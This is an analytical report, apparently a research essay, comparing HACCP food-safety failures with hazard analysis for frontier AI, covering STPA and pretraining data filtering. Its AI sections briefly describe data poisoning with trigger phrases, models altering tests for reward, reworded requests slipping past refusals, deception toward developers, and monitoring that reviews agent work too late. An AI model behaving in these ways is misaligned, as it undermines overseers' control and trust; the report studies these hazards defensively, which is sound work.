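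A 2004 meeting of United Nations experts did not identify *C. botulinum* as a hazard in powdered formula, and the Codex hygiene code for formula adopted the same position, according to *Detection and characterization of Clostridium botulinum isolated from powdered infant formula* (Nadala, Themeli and colleagues, 2026). A team that followed this guidance would have left the bacterium out of its HACCP plan and set no control for it. Because this evidence concerns industry-wide guidance rather than ByHeart's own hazard analysis, it supports this explanation of the outbreak but does not prove it.

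ByHeart, which commissioned the study and employs some of its authors, also has an interest in presenting the hazard as unforeseeable. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, disputes that it was. In Marler Blog's *The FDA has now written the infant formula industry three letters* (2026), he points out that the FDA wrote to every American formula maker in March 2023, naming *C. botulinum* and saying that it had already investigated botulism in babies fed powdered formula. The letter also told companies that if the formula plant does not treat an ingredient to kill pathogens, the supplier must control the hazard.

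Marler's argument is stronger. The severity of a paralysing toxin in food for newborns should outweigh its rarity, as with *E. coli* O157:H7 in beef patties. A competent team could have missed the hazard by relying on international guidance, but after the 2023 letter it had a clear reason to look again.

If a plan omits a hazard, the plan's own checks are unlikely to reveal it. In May 2025 the FDA passed ByHeart a complaint about a baby's illness, which nobody has shown to be botulism. According to the FDA's *Establishment Inspection Report* on ByHeart's Portland site, the company reviewed batch records, ingredient certificates, microbiological results and swabs from the plant. The company found no evidence of contamination and concluded that all its process controls had worked. Such a review compares production with the plan, so it can find no problem even when the plan itself is wrong.

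### An indicator that missed the spores

The international guidance recommended counting sulphite-reducing clostridia (SRC), a broader group of related bacteria, instead of testing for *C. botulinum* itself. A high count was expected to indicate poor control of spores in general.

Nadala and colleagues compared this count with a genetic test for botulinum toxin genes, using 36 samples of finished formula and 70 of the base powder ByHeart used to make it. Ten samples tested positive on the genetic test, and further sequencing confirmed eight of them. The SRC count detected nothing in those ten samples but was positive in three others, all of which tested negative for the toxin genes.

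The main reason is probably that the SRC count is much less sensitive than the genetic test. It detects bacteria only at around 10 per gram, or 10,000 per kilogram. Before the genetic test, the laboratory let any spores in a 100-gram sample multiply, so a single spore could in principle give a positive result. In the worst lot, 4 of 12 samples were positive. If spores were scattered at random and the test caught every one, the average number per 100 grams was −ln(8/12), or about 0.4. That is roughly four spores per kilogram, about 1/2,500 of the lowest level the SRC count can detect.

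Applying the indicator more strictly would not have solved the problem. Nara Organics, another formula company, set its limit at 10 SRC per gram, while the international guidance allowed up to 100. It tested every batch as raw ingredients, as powder during production and as packaged formula, according to *Organic Infant Formulas Caused Back-to-Back Botulism Outbreaks* (Henderson, 2026). In 2026 its formula still gave four babies botulism. The milk came from the same suppliers as ByHeart's, and bacteria from one of the four babies matched samples from the earlier outbreak.

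Poor records made the second outbreak harder to prevent. During the ByHeart investigation, the FDA asked the milk supplier, Organic West Milk, who else made formula with its milk. Henderson reports that the customer list the supplier provided was incomplete and did not lead the agency to Nara.

Adding *C. botulinum* to every hazard analysis won't by itself give formula makers a way to control it. In July 2026 the FDA reminded them that they must already analyse hazards in their ingredients and check suppliers where a supplier controls the hazard. That same month, manufacturers, scientists and regulators at a meeting concluded that the industry had no standard test for the spores, and did not know how many make a baby ill or how much a plant would have to reduce them. The Reagan-Udall Foundation for the FDA's *Applying the Science of Infant Formula Safety* (2026), which ByHeart and a dairy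 trade association funded, lists filtration and machines that spin bacteria out of milk as possible controls, but says they still need to be validated.

Better testing can't fill the gap either. Confirming a positive result can take two weeks or more. One established method, described in Scientific American's *Botulism outbreaks linked to infant formula underscore the limits of testing*, is to inject mice with the suspect material and wait up to four days to see whether they die. Sampling can also miss contamination. The 12 clean samples from the third lot of ByHeart's formula show, at 95% confidence, only that no more than about 22% of its 100-gram portions were contaminated.

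### Contamination after the control point

A control point protects food only from hazards that are present when the food passes through it. In *HACCP*, David Rosenblatt, a veterinarian writing for the pet food industry, describes a dryer that reliably kills bacteria, followed by a packaging line where bird droppings fall on the product. The critical control point in his example works perfectly, but people still get *Salmonella*.

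A Maple Leaf Foods plant in Toronto had a HACCP plan, as Canadian rules required, but its cooked, sliced meats caused a *Listeria* outbreak in 2008. Sheila Weatherill, whom the Canadian government appointed to investigate, reported in 2009 that the outbreak had made 57 people ill and killed 22 of them. She concluded that *Listeria* had probably built up deep inside the slicing machines, where normal cleaning did not reach.

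The plant's staff had repeatedly found *Listeria* on surfaces in 2007 and 2008. Each time, they cleaned the area and carried on once later swabs came back negative. This looked like a completed corrective action, but it did not remove the underlying cause. Analysing the results together might have shown that the bacterium was coming back from the same source, but the staff did not do this. The rules also did not require them to tell government inspectors about the positive results.

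*Listeria* outbreaks continued even after knowledge of the bacterium improved. In 2024, contaminated meat from a Boar's Head plant in Virginia made 61 people ill and killed ten. Government inspectors had recorded dozens of violations there over the previous year, including mould, insects and meat residue on equipment, but the plant kept running.

The most important control in both plants was sanitation, a prerequisite programme. Cleaning a slicer often has only a schedule and a signature, while a cooking step has a validated temperature and a continuous record, even though a poorly cleaned slicer can recontaminate cooked food. ISO 22000, an international standard first published in 2005, is meant to correct this imbalance. According to Rosenblatt, companies that follow it must identify the prerequisites that are critical to safety and manage them as rigorously as critical control points.

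### False records and trusting inspectors

In September 2005 an outbreak of *E. coli* O157 spread through schools in South Wales. It made 157 people ill, most of them children, and killed Mason Jones, who was five. The source was cooked meat from John Tudor & Son, a butcher's business that supplied school meals.

A public inquiry chaired by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington concluded in 2009 that the bacteria had most likely spread through a vacuum-packing machine that the business used for both raw and cooked meat. The owner, William Tudor, had falsified records important to food safety and lied to inspectors. He went to prison for food safety offences.

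The business had a HACCP plan, but it contained errors and misleading statements that local council inspectors should have noticed. The inspectors visited the premises and saw paperwork, but they gave too much weight to what Tudor told them. Pennington found that they had not properly assessed how he managed food safety.

HACCP depends heavily on records because inspectors can't watch every batch. This works only if inspectors can tell real records from invented ones. A retort's temperature is harder to fake when a machine prints it on a chart, but a cleaning log that a manager can fill in at his desk offers little protection against false entries. To address this weakness, Pennington recommended that inspectors normally arrive unannounced and routinely talk to employees, who may know that the practice on the floor differs from the plan.

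### A favourable audit of an unsafe plant

Peanut Corporation of America sold peanut butter and paste that other companies put in crackers, biscuits and ice cream. According to the CDC, *Salmonella* from its products made 714 people ill in 46 states in 2008 and 2009 and may have contributed to nine deaths. US law did not require a HACCP plan for peanut products at the time, so the case is better evidence about the outside checks that customers relied on than about HACCP.

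One of those checks was a private audit. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, a food inspection company, rated the plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". Peanut Corporation had paid for the audit, and customers including Kellogg accepted the result. Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it.

FDA inspectors who arrived in January 2009 found that the company had shipped products after its own tests had detected *Salmonella*. Roasting, which should kill the bacterium, was the plant's most important control, but the company had not validated it by establishing what temperature and belt speed the roaster needed. In 2014 a jury convicted the company's owner and two others of crimes that included defrauding customers about test results.

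The two audits probably differed partly because the auditors had different incentives. Nestlé would have used the peanuts in its own products, so its auditors had good reason to find faults. The 2008 auditor was working for a company that needed a good score. More generally, Rosenblatt says, companies that adopt HACCP only because a customer demands it tend to seek the cheapest and least demanding certificate. He advises buyers to also send a skilled auditor of their own.

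### When no step can destroy the hazard

Better inspectors and cleaner slicers would have helped in most of these cases. But two longstanding critics of HACCP argue that some foods have no adequate control point to inspect.

William Sperber, a food microbiologist who co-wrote the history of HACCP described earlier, made the more moderate argument in *HACCP does not work from Farm to Table* (2005). He accepts that HACCP succeeded in food processing, where it replaced tests that could not detect rare contamination. But he argues that this success led people to expect, wrongly, that HACCP would work at every step from the farm to the dinner table, when most of those steps have no definitive control point that could eliminate or control the hazard. Farms and shops can still take useful precautions, but Sperber says these are mostly prerequisite programmes rather than HACCP.

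Dean Cliver, a professor of food safety at the University of California, Davis, argues in *HACCP Is Dead*, an opinion piece for the Institute of Food Technologists, that HACCP turned into a "fashionable, hollow acronym" because of how regulators imposed it. In the space programme, he writes, a food without an adequate control point did not fly. When regulators made HACCP compulsory for foods such as raw meat, companies had to name a control point for every hazard they identified, whether or not a good one existed. This sometimes meant redefining a critical control point as a step that only reduces the hazard to an acceptable level.

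Canned food and raw poultry are good tests of both arguments. Canning supports Sperber's argument because the retort, which heats the sealed cans, is a definitive control point, and the plant can show from a temperature chart that it worked. Canning doesn't quite fit Cliver's distinction between eliminating and reducing, because heat only reduces the number of spores. People call this elimination because the reduction is so large compared with the likely contamination.

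Suppose a chicken carcass carries 1,000 *Salmonella* bacteria and a chemical wash kills 90% of them. About 100 remain, and a second, equally effective wash leaves about ten. Both washes help, but the plant doesn't know how many bacteria each bird carried to begin with, and some survivors may multiply before anyone cooks the bird.

When a step reduces a hazard without eliminating it, the plan needs a reason for accepting the level that remains. Canners can justify that level with measured bacterial death rates and a large margin of safety. The original American standard for chicken matched the existing contamination rate of 20%, which nobody had shown to be safe. Cliver's criticism is justified here, because a plant could meet the standard with a step that left one bird in five contaminated.

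Raw poultry also fits Sperber's prediction, since HACCP plans alone did not stop broiler contamination from rising after 2000. But contamination then fell once regulators put more pressure on plants. This counts against the strongest version of Cliver's view, because the plants had no step that eliminates the hazard and still reduced it. Controls that remove much of a hazard don't deserve to be called "hollow", but calling them critical control points, the same name given to a retort, suggests more certainty than they can provide.

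A company's choice of product partly determines whether its process includes a step that eliminates the hazard. A plant that cooks chicken before packing it can use the oven as a true critical control point. If the plant sells the chicken raw, the only reliable eliminating step is cooking in the customer's kitchen, where nobody checks the temperature or keeps a record.

Infant formula shows the same contrast. Liquid formula comes under the federal rules for preventing botulism in low-acid canned food, but powdered formula doesn't, as Marler Blog points out. According to Nadala and colleagues, neither the powder nor its dairy ingredients get a heat treatment that could reduce heat-resistant *C. botulinum* spores even a millionfold. So besides the gap in the guidance, ByHeart's outbreak had a second cause, which was that no step in the process could destroy the spores, even if a perfect hazard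 analysis had identified them. Codex calls for changing the product or the process in that situation.

Cliver wanted the meat industry to kill the bacteria by irradiating raw ground beef and poultry after sealing them in their final packages, which would prevent recontamination until the customer opened the pack. American regulators already permitted this, but Cliver could not buy such meat at his supermarket. He blamed activists for frightening the public and retailers, and Congress for classifying irradiation as an additive, which complicated safety testing. His account of the politics is one-sided, and the article gives no contamination figures. Still, it shows that raw meat lacks a step to eliminate bacteria partly by choice.

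### Is poor practice to blame?

Defenders of HACCP reply that the method works but companies apply it badly. Rosenblatt says its effectiveness is beyond dispute when a company uses it properly. He attributes failures to weak prerequisites, changes that nobody assessed, poor verification, a lack of expertise and misleading certificates. He adds that many companies neglect the system once they are certified. His article names no outbreaks and offers no data, so it is best read as an experienced practitioner's opinion.

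A related explanation is food safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that determine how a company's staff treat safety when nobody is checking. Manning, Luning and Wallace (2019) argue in *The Evolution and Cultural Framing of Food Safety Management Systems* that the technical parts of these systems have changed little, while researchers increasingly recognise that an organisation's culture can help or undermine them. The paper also reviews obstacles to adopting HACCP, including missing prerequisites, a lack of skills or motivation, cost, and a feeling that the exercise is bureaucratic.

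This reply explains South Wales and Peanut Corporation well. Both businesses had a step that could have made the food safe, but their managers deceived the people checking it. It also explains most of what happened at Maple Leaf, where the plant needed to take its slicers apart and study its own test results. Even canning, where the science of heating food to destroy botulinum spores is sound, depends on plants applying it reliably. In 2007 chilli sauce from an American cannery gave eight people botulism, and investigators found faults in how the plant operated its retorts, the pressure vessels that heat the cans.

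However, this explanation becomes circular if every outbreak counts as proof that someone applied HACCP badly, because then no outbreak could count against HACCP. "Poor culture" is especially easy to diagnose once people are ill. A fairer test is whether someone could have identified the failure before the outbreak by comparing what the plant did with what good practice required at the time. In South Wales, an inspector could have seen that one machine was packing both raw and cooked meat.

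By that standard, the defence only partly explains the formula outbreaks. A more alert industry might have acted on the FDA's 2023 letter and demanded more from its milk suppliers. But Nara was already stricter than the international guidance. Its indicator still could not detect spores at the levels that make babies ill, so running the same test more diligently would not have protected anyone.

The defence also fails for raw poultry. A plant can have an honest manager, clean equipment, trained staff and an accurate plan, and still ship chicken with *Salmonella* on it. Rosenblatt concedes that a critical control point could seldom have prevented the major incidents at certified plants. He therefore argues for stronger prerequisites, which is sensible for contaminated slicers and packaging lines but doesn't help much when the hazard arrives in the raw material and no later step can destroy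 it.

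## What are the steps in making a frontier model, and where do hazards arise?

A flow diagram for a food plant begins with deliveries of raw materials and ends with the customer. A diagram for a frontier model would begin with text, much of it copied from the internet, and end with people using the model or training it further. The steps in between are roughly the same from one developer to another, so an outsider can sketch the diagram even though companies keep many of the details secret.

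### From raw text to a released model

Developers start by collecting data. They copy websites, books and computer code, license some material from publishers and pay people to write more. Filtering software then removes duplicates, spam and some harmful text.

Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, turns this data into a model. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. The model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct answer more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can write fluently about most subjects. Developers control what it learns only indirectly, through their choice of data and training method.

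A pre-trained model can continue a piece of text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training changes this through examples and rewards. In training by examples, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In training by reward, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring system might be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or another model that predicts which answers people would prefer.

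The company, sometimes with outside testers, then evaluates the model by measuring what it can do and how it behaves. Employees may already be using it, for example to write code. To release the model, the company either lets customers send requests to a copy on computers it controls or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Later, the company or a customer can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset.

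Besides these steps, a Codex flow diagram would show outside inputs, outsourced work, rework, and intermediate products that leave the process early. The table is a reconstruction for a typical frontier model, since no developer appears to have published such a diagram.

| Step | Outside inputs and outsourced work | What goes back or leaves early |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Websites, licensed text, paid writers | Rejected data |
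| Pre-training | Software packages, rented computers | Checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) |
| Post-training by examples | Answers from contractors and other models | Checkpoints |
| Post-training by reward | Tasks, scoring programs, human graders | Checkpoints, and model answers that become training data |
| Evaluation | Test questions, outside testers | Models that need more post-training |
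| Internal use | Employees' instructions, company code | Code and data that feed into later models |
| Release | Customers' requests | Conversations that may become training data |
| Later fine-tuning | Customers' data | Altered models |

The outside inputs include software packages as well as text. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* warns that managing these packages poorly can expose a model to attack. Outsourced work is easy to leave off a diagram because it happens elsewhere, but if a contractor's staff grade a model's answers, their habits and mistakes affect the product.

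The equivalent of reworking leftovers is training a model on text that earlier models wrote.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 analysis by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, describes a less obvious loop at a hypothetical but typical AI company. Employees use agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, to write code for the company's codebase. Agents then read that codebase when they start their next task. Over months, the company's tests and documentation come to reflect the agents' judgement, so the tests may stop catching mistakes that the agents make consistently. The analysis relies on public documents, so it identifies a plausible problem but doesn't show that it has happened.

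Intermediate products may matter even more. A company might give employees a new model before testing is finished, and some will use it for important work. Unlike partly processed food, an unreleased model may be able to change the process itself, by editing the code that trains or tests its successor. A control point at public release comes too late to prevent harm inside the company.

Codex requires this diagram to be confirmed on site, which an outsider can't do. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published safety policies, risk reports and laws. These documents described automated controls in some detail but didn't name who was responsible for several important jobs, including reporting incidents and deciding when to pause or restrict a model. The companies may well have assigned those jobs internally, and a HACCP team inside a company could find out by asking.

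### Four origins of hazards

A finished model can contain a hazard for four reasons, all of which have parallels in food.

| Origin | Example in food | Example in a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| It enters with the inputs | Milk powder contains botulism spores | Someone plants web pages that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase |
| It forms during the process | Frying potatoes produces acrylamide, a probable carcinogen | A model that earns reward for passing software tests learns to alter the tests |
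| It survives a control | Spores survive pasteurisation | A model trained to refuse dangerous requests answers one that a user has reworded |
| It returns after a control | A dirty slicer recontaminates cooked meat | A customer's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals |

Where a hazard arises limits where a control can work. Removing planted web pages won't stop a model from altering its tests, because the scoring system encourages that behaviour. A test before release can't detect the effects of a customer's later fine-tuning.

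Some hazards belong in two rows. A planted phrase enters with the data, and its effect may survive post-training if nobody uses the phrase at that stage. The team should record the hazard at both steps, because it could look for a control at either one.

Hazards that form during training are probably the hardest to anticipate. Food chemists can predict that frying food hotter and longer will generally produce more acrylamide. AI developers know that models tend to exploit flaws in a scoring system, but they have no comparable way to predict which flaw a model will exploit or how learning to exploit it will affect the model's behavior on other tasks.

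### How close has anyone come to proposing HACCP for AI?

The software developer Bert Hubert made a similar proposal for cybersecurity in *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety*. Germs and hackers are both hard to see, both can arrive through a supplier, and one careless employee can let either in. Hubert argues that safety comes mostly from continuously doing the right things and measuring that you do them, rather than from buying equipment. He cites a rule that kitchens must check the temperature of hot food every four hours or label it with a discard time, so failing to measure is itself a breach.

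Hubert also observes that a food company can't avoid the rules by saying its process is too complex to monitor. He assumes that companies therefore design processes they can monitor. This is a useful challenge to AI developers, who also design their own training processes. But his essay is an analogy and includes no worked plan for a computer system. He does note that two industries outside food, water treatment and pharmaceuticals, have adopted HACCP's concepts.

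No one seems to have proposed HACCP for frontier AI, but Koessler and Schuett (2023) considered it in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from other industries that AI companies could use to assess catastrophic risks. They listed HACCP in an appendix of techniques they left out. They thought it might be "too simplistic" for catastrophes that involve complex interactions between events, and noted that it goes beyond assessing risks into treating them.

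The second reason is that HACCP fell outside the review's scope because it covers controlling risks as well as assessing them. That isn't a weakness for a developer that needs to do both. The objection about complexity is more serious, but Koessler and Schuett state it in one row of a table and don't test it on an example. They make much the same objection to several other established methods, including failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which helped inspire HACCP in the space programme.

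Other researchers have nevertheless adapted FMEA to machine learning. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides the development of a self-driving vehicle's model into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model. For each step, it lists what could go wrong and how to prevent it. For example, if data arrives late, the model may learn from the wrong season, so the team should specify the season and conditions when it requests the data.

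The result looks a lot like a HACCP worksheet. The main difference is that many of the precautions, such as collecting data on a wide variety of situations, are good practices without critical limits, which makes them closer to prerequisite programmes than to critical control points. A vehicle's developers also know what job the model has to do, whereas customers use a frontier model for purposes its developers may never have considered.

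The chemical industry's hazard and operability study (HAZOP) has also been adapted to machine learning. A HAZOP team takes each part of a process and uses guide words such as "no", "less" and "part of" to imagine how it could depart from the design. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to an underwater robot. It redefines "less", which in a chemical plant might mean too little water, to mean too little data. It also covers deliberately poisoned data and labelling mistakes, both of which enter with the inputs.

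### Looking for faulty interactions

Koessler and Schuett suggested that System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) might suit catastrophic AI risks better than HACCP. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed.

STPA is meant to find the kind of problem Maple Leaf Foods had, where staff cleaned up after each positive *Listeria* swab without realising that the bacterium kept coming back from the same source. In STPA's terms, the staff were the controller, cleaning was their control action, and the swabs were their feedback. Their picture of the plant was wrong, and the way they used the feedback didn't correct it.

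An STPA team works through four steps:

1. Name the losses it wants to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them in the worst conditions.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the feedback each controller receives.
3. For every control action, ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to do it wrongly, to do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop too soon.
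4. Work out why each of those things might happen, and set safety requirements to prevent it.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied these steps to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, where the loss to prevent was a leak of the company's intellectual property. In one resulting scenario, the safety team detects a problem but delays shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish important work. Testing the model wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the fault lies in who has authority to stop the agent.

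Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem with timing. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe systems that review an agent's work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive after an employee has approved the agent's code. The harmful code would then be in use even though the review and the approval both followed the procedure.

STPA would give AI companies a more systematic way to identify hazards than they have described in public. According to Mylius, their safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no structured method. STPA also links each safety requirement to a particular loss, which would help a team decide what to revise after a change to the model or its safeguards. HACCP also requires revision after such changes.

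Estimates of the effort STPA requires vary. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an online service. Google judged that fixing them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about preventing AI catastrophes because it is a hindsight judgement about the reliability of a service. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) is less optimistic, describing STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and poorly suited to rapid software development.

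Nobody has shown that STPA finds more AI hazards than a good alternative. Mylius identified causes missing from an earlier safety argument for the same scenario, but that argument was a sketch that didn't aim to be complete. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The results also depend on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different diagrams and identify different hazards from the same documents. HACCP teams also rely on judgement, though they can usually check it against laboratory data.

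A more basic limitation is that STPA mostly examines the controls around a model, while many of the hazards in the table above come from the training itself. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to write prompts that help engineers find ways an organisation could lose control of an AI system. They say their work doesn't address alignment, meaning whether a model's goals match what people want, and doesn't fully cover systems that modify their own training. They also say it is an open question, without evidence, whether their work would apply to AI as capable as humans across most tasks.

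STPA can cover development as well as use. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested it on an infection warning system for premature babies, an automated insulin injector and image-generating models. They found that its steps carried over with some changes. They also note that engineers usually use STPA to prevent outcomes everyone agrees are unsafe, such as plane crashes, but people disagree about which effects of AI are harmful. A team using HACCP would face the same disagreement when deciding what level of a hazard is acceptable.

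### Is an unprecedented catastrophe "reasonably likely"?

A HACCP team can look up contamination rates to decide whether *Salmonella* on chicken is reasonably likely to occur without control, but there are no past cases of catastrophic loss of control over AI to count. Carlucci and colleagues add that researchers have no established way to break such an event into steps and estimate the likelihood of each, and that tests of a model's propensity to cause one are too immature to rely on.

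A record without catastrophes is limited evidence of safety. If developers had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, that would rule out only a risk above about 3% per model at 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that applies to clean food samples. This also assumes that future models will be like past ones, although developers are trying to make them more capable.

Combining likelihood and severity into one score can also rank a rare catastrophe below a moderate fault. The version of FMEA that Schmitt and colleagues adapted ranks each failure by multiplying its ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. If each rating runs from 1 to 10, as is common, a catastrophe rated 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 10 for difficulty of detection scores 100. A moderate fault rated 5 on all three scores 125, so it ranks higher.

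HACCP partly avoids this problem because it treats the bacterium as the hazard, not the death it might cause. A formula maker asks whether spores are likely to be in the powder, then considers how much harm they could do. An AI team can ask whether training is likely to produce a dangerous capability. Developers train models to write and correct code, so skill at finding security flaws is a likely result, whether or not anyone has yet used it to cause a catastrophe.

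This works less well for a property that is hard to detect, such as a tendency to deceive the developers only when the deception would succeed. The team may exclude a serious hazard if it requires evidence that the property has already occurred, but its list will never end if it includes every danger someone can imagine.

In the ByHeart outbreak, a formula maker that waited for a precedent would have acted too late, but it already had the FDA's warning and a known way for the spores to cause severe harm. As a reasonable compromise, an AI team could similarly treat a hazard as significant if there is a credible explanation of how it would arise and the harm would be extreme. The team would then have to give written reasons for leaving such a hazard out.

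### Could STPA supply the hazard list?

*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems trained by reinforcement learning, calls STPA a worst-case method. STPA therefore does not consider how likely a hazard is, which makes it an attractive source for the hazard list that a HACCP plan needs.

However, Mylius started with a list of 18 hazards that he assumed had come from earlier threat modelling, in which experts work out who or what could cause harm and how. He examined one of these hazards in detail and found ways it could lead to a loss, but he didn't test whether STPA would have discovered it. He suggests that the results could be used to update the threat model, which might add hazards on a second attempt, but he doesn't demonstrate this.

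The word "hazard" also means different things in the two methods. In STPA it means a dangerous state of the whole system, such as safeguards too weak for the model's abilities, while in HACCP it means something in the product, which a particular step might remove. So a team couldn't simply copy STPA's hazards into a HACCP plan and look for the step that controls each one.

Choosing which hazards matter is also difficult. Hong and colleagues used a language model to help apply STPA to a simple app that recommends hiking trails. It produced 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50 under human supervision. The 50 included sending people to trails in dangerous conditions, but also failing to personalise recommendations and lacking a central dashboard. HACCP needs a much shorter list of significant hazards. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because the necessary incident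 data isn't public and any ranking would look more precise than it was.

Automating the analysis also creates hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA, and found hazards such as a tampered description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. A developer that asked its model to list the model's own hazards would have a further reason for caution, because a deceptive model might omit the most important one.

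STPA is therefore more useful once a list of hazards exists. Threat modelling, capability tests and incident reports could supply that list, and a team could then use STPA to check whether each planned control might act too late or rely on wrong assumptions about the model. Model upgrades would be a good place to start. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an upgrade can change an agent's behaviour overnight, while its monitoring systems are still set up for the previous model.

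## Can hazards be controlled in the training data?

The earliest place to control a hazard is the dataset, before any training. For example, a developer can remove text about making pathogens more dangerous so that the model never learns from it. This step, called data filtering, is the strongest candidate for a critical control point (CCP) in model development because knowledge is very hard to remove once a model has it. Researchers have tried "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training consistently undoes such methods within a few hundred steps.

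Filtering works only on hazards that someone can recognise in the text. Some documents can harm a model without looking dangerous, and these need a different kind of control.

### How a filter works

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, published an unusually detailed account of a filter. Their target was biological knowledge related to weapons, and the filter worked in five steps:

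1. Collect examples. They used 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats, along with papers on ordinary biology for contrast.
2. Make a list of warning terms. A language model extracted specialist terms from the threat-related papers, which left 6,178 after pruning.
3. Search every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two stayed in the dataset, which cleared about 92% of them cheaply.
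4. Score the rest. A classifier (a small model trained on labelled examples) gave each remaining document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it was to be hazardous.
5. Remove every document that scored above a threshold.

A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. Even the version with the classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

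Lowering the threshold misses fewer hazardous documents but removes more harmless ones. In the smaller, higher-quality dataset used late in pre-training, a threshold of 0.5 removed 2% of documents, a threshold of 0.0105 removed 5%, and the term list alone removed 9%. The term list caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged there were harmless. Hazardous documents are rarer in a real dataset, so the proportion of removed documents that are harmless is probably much higher.

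Catching 98% of hazardous documents amounts to about 1.7 tenfold reductions, while canners require twelve. If a dataset contained 100,000 hazardous documents, about 2,000 would remain. The remaining hazard depends on how much a model learns from those 2,000, and no one has a figure for that as dependable as the death rate of botulinum spores.

Validating a filter takes two kinds of test. The quick one is to run the classifier on labelled documents and count its mistakes. A slower test is to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then compare how well they answer questions about the material the filter removes.

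Anthropic's experience shows why testing a classifier on labelled documents isn't enough. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best one on labelled documents was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they combined it with a cheaper classifier in a two-step filter. The model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. The cheaper classifier alone worked better than the two-step filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the labelled documents, which language models had written, differed too much from real training text.

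The slow test can also give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of four-option questions, on which always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. Three other models answered about a third of the questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions before comparing their own models, much as a plant has to calibrate its thermometer before relying on the readings.

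### How much does filtering remove?

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) from scratch. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, the strict filter cut the score from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a second format, which scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, no better than guessing. The filtered model may have done better in the first format by exploiting patterns in the options, though it may also have kept some real knowledge. Average performance on four general tests barely changed, at 55.5% with the filter and 56.1% without it.

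Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. It reduced the score on a similar test from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to the score expected from guessing, without significantly lowering scores on the general tests.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried removing whole documents from the training data, and also removing only individual tokens (words or parts of words), which spares the harmless text around them. Their largest model trained with tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

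Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. When scaled from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only about a third as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but almost as much on other proteins.

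| Experiment | Parameters | Data removed | Effect on target knowledge | Effect on other abilities | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8–9% of documents | 43.0% to 35.4%, or 36.3% to 24.4%, depending on format | Very small | Resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents scoring above 0.939 | 33.7% to 30.8% | No significant loss | Not tested |
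| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 3–50% of tokens in threshold tests | Near guessing on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology | 13 times as many tokens as unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Up to 4.8% of protein entries | Clear loss on viral proteins | Almost none | Undone for under $80 |

The trend with size is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than the models tested. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A developer who validates a filter on a small model therefore can't be sure it will work on a large one, whereas a canner can extrapolate from test results because spores keep dying at the same rate.

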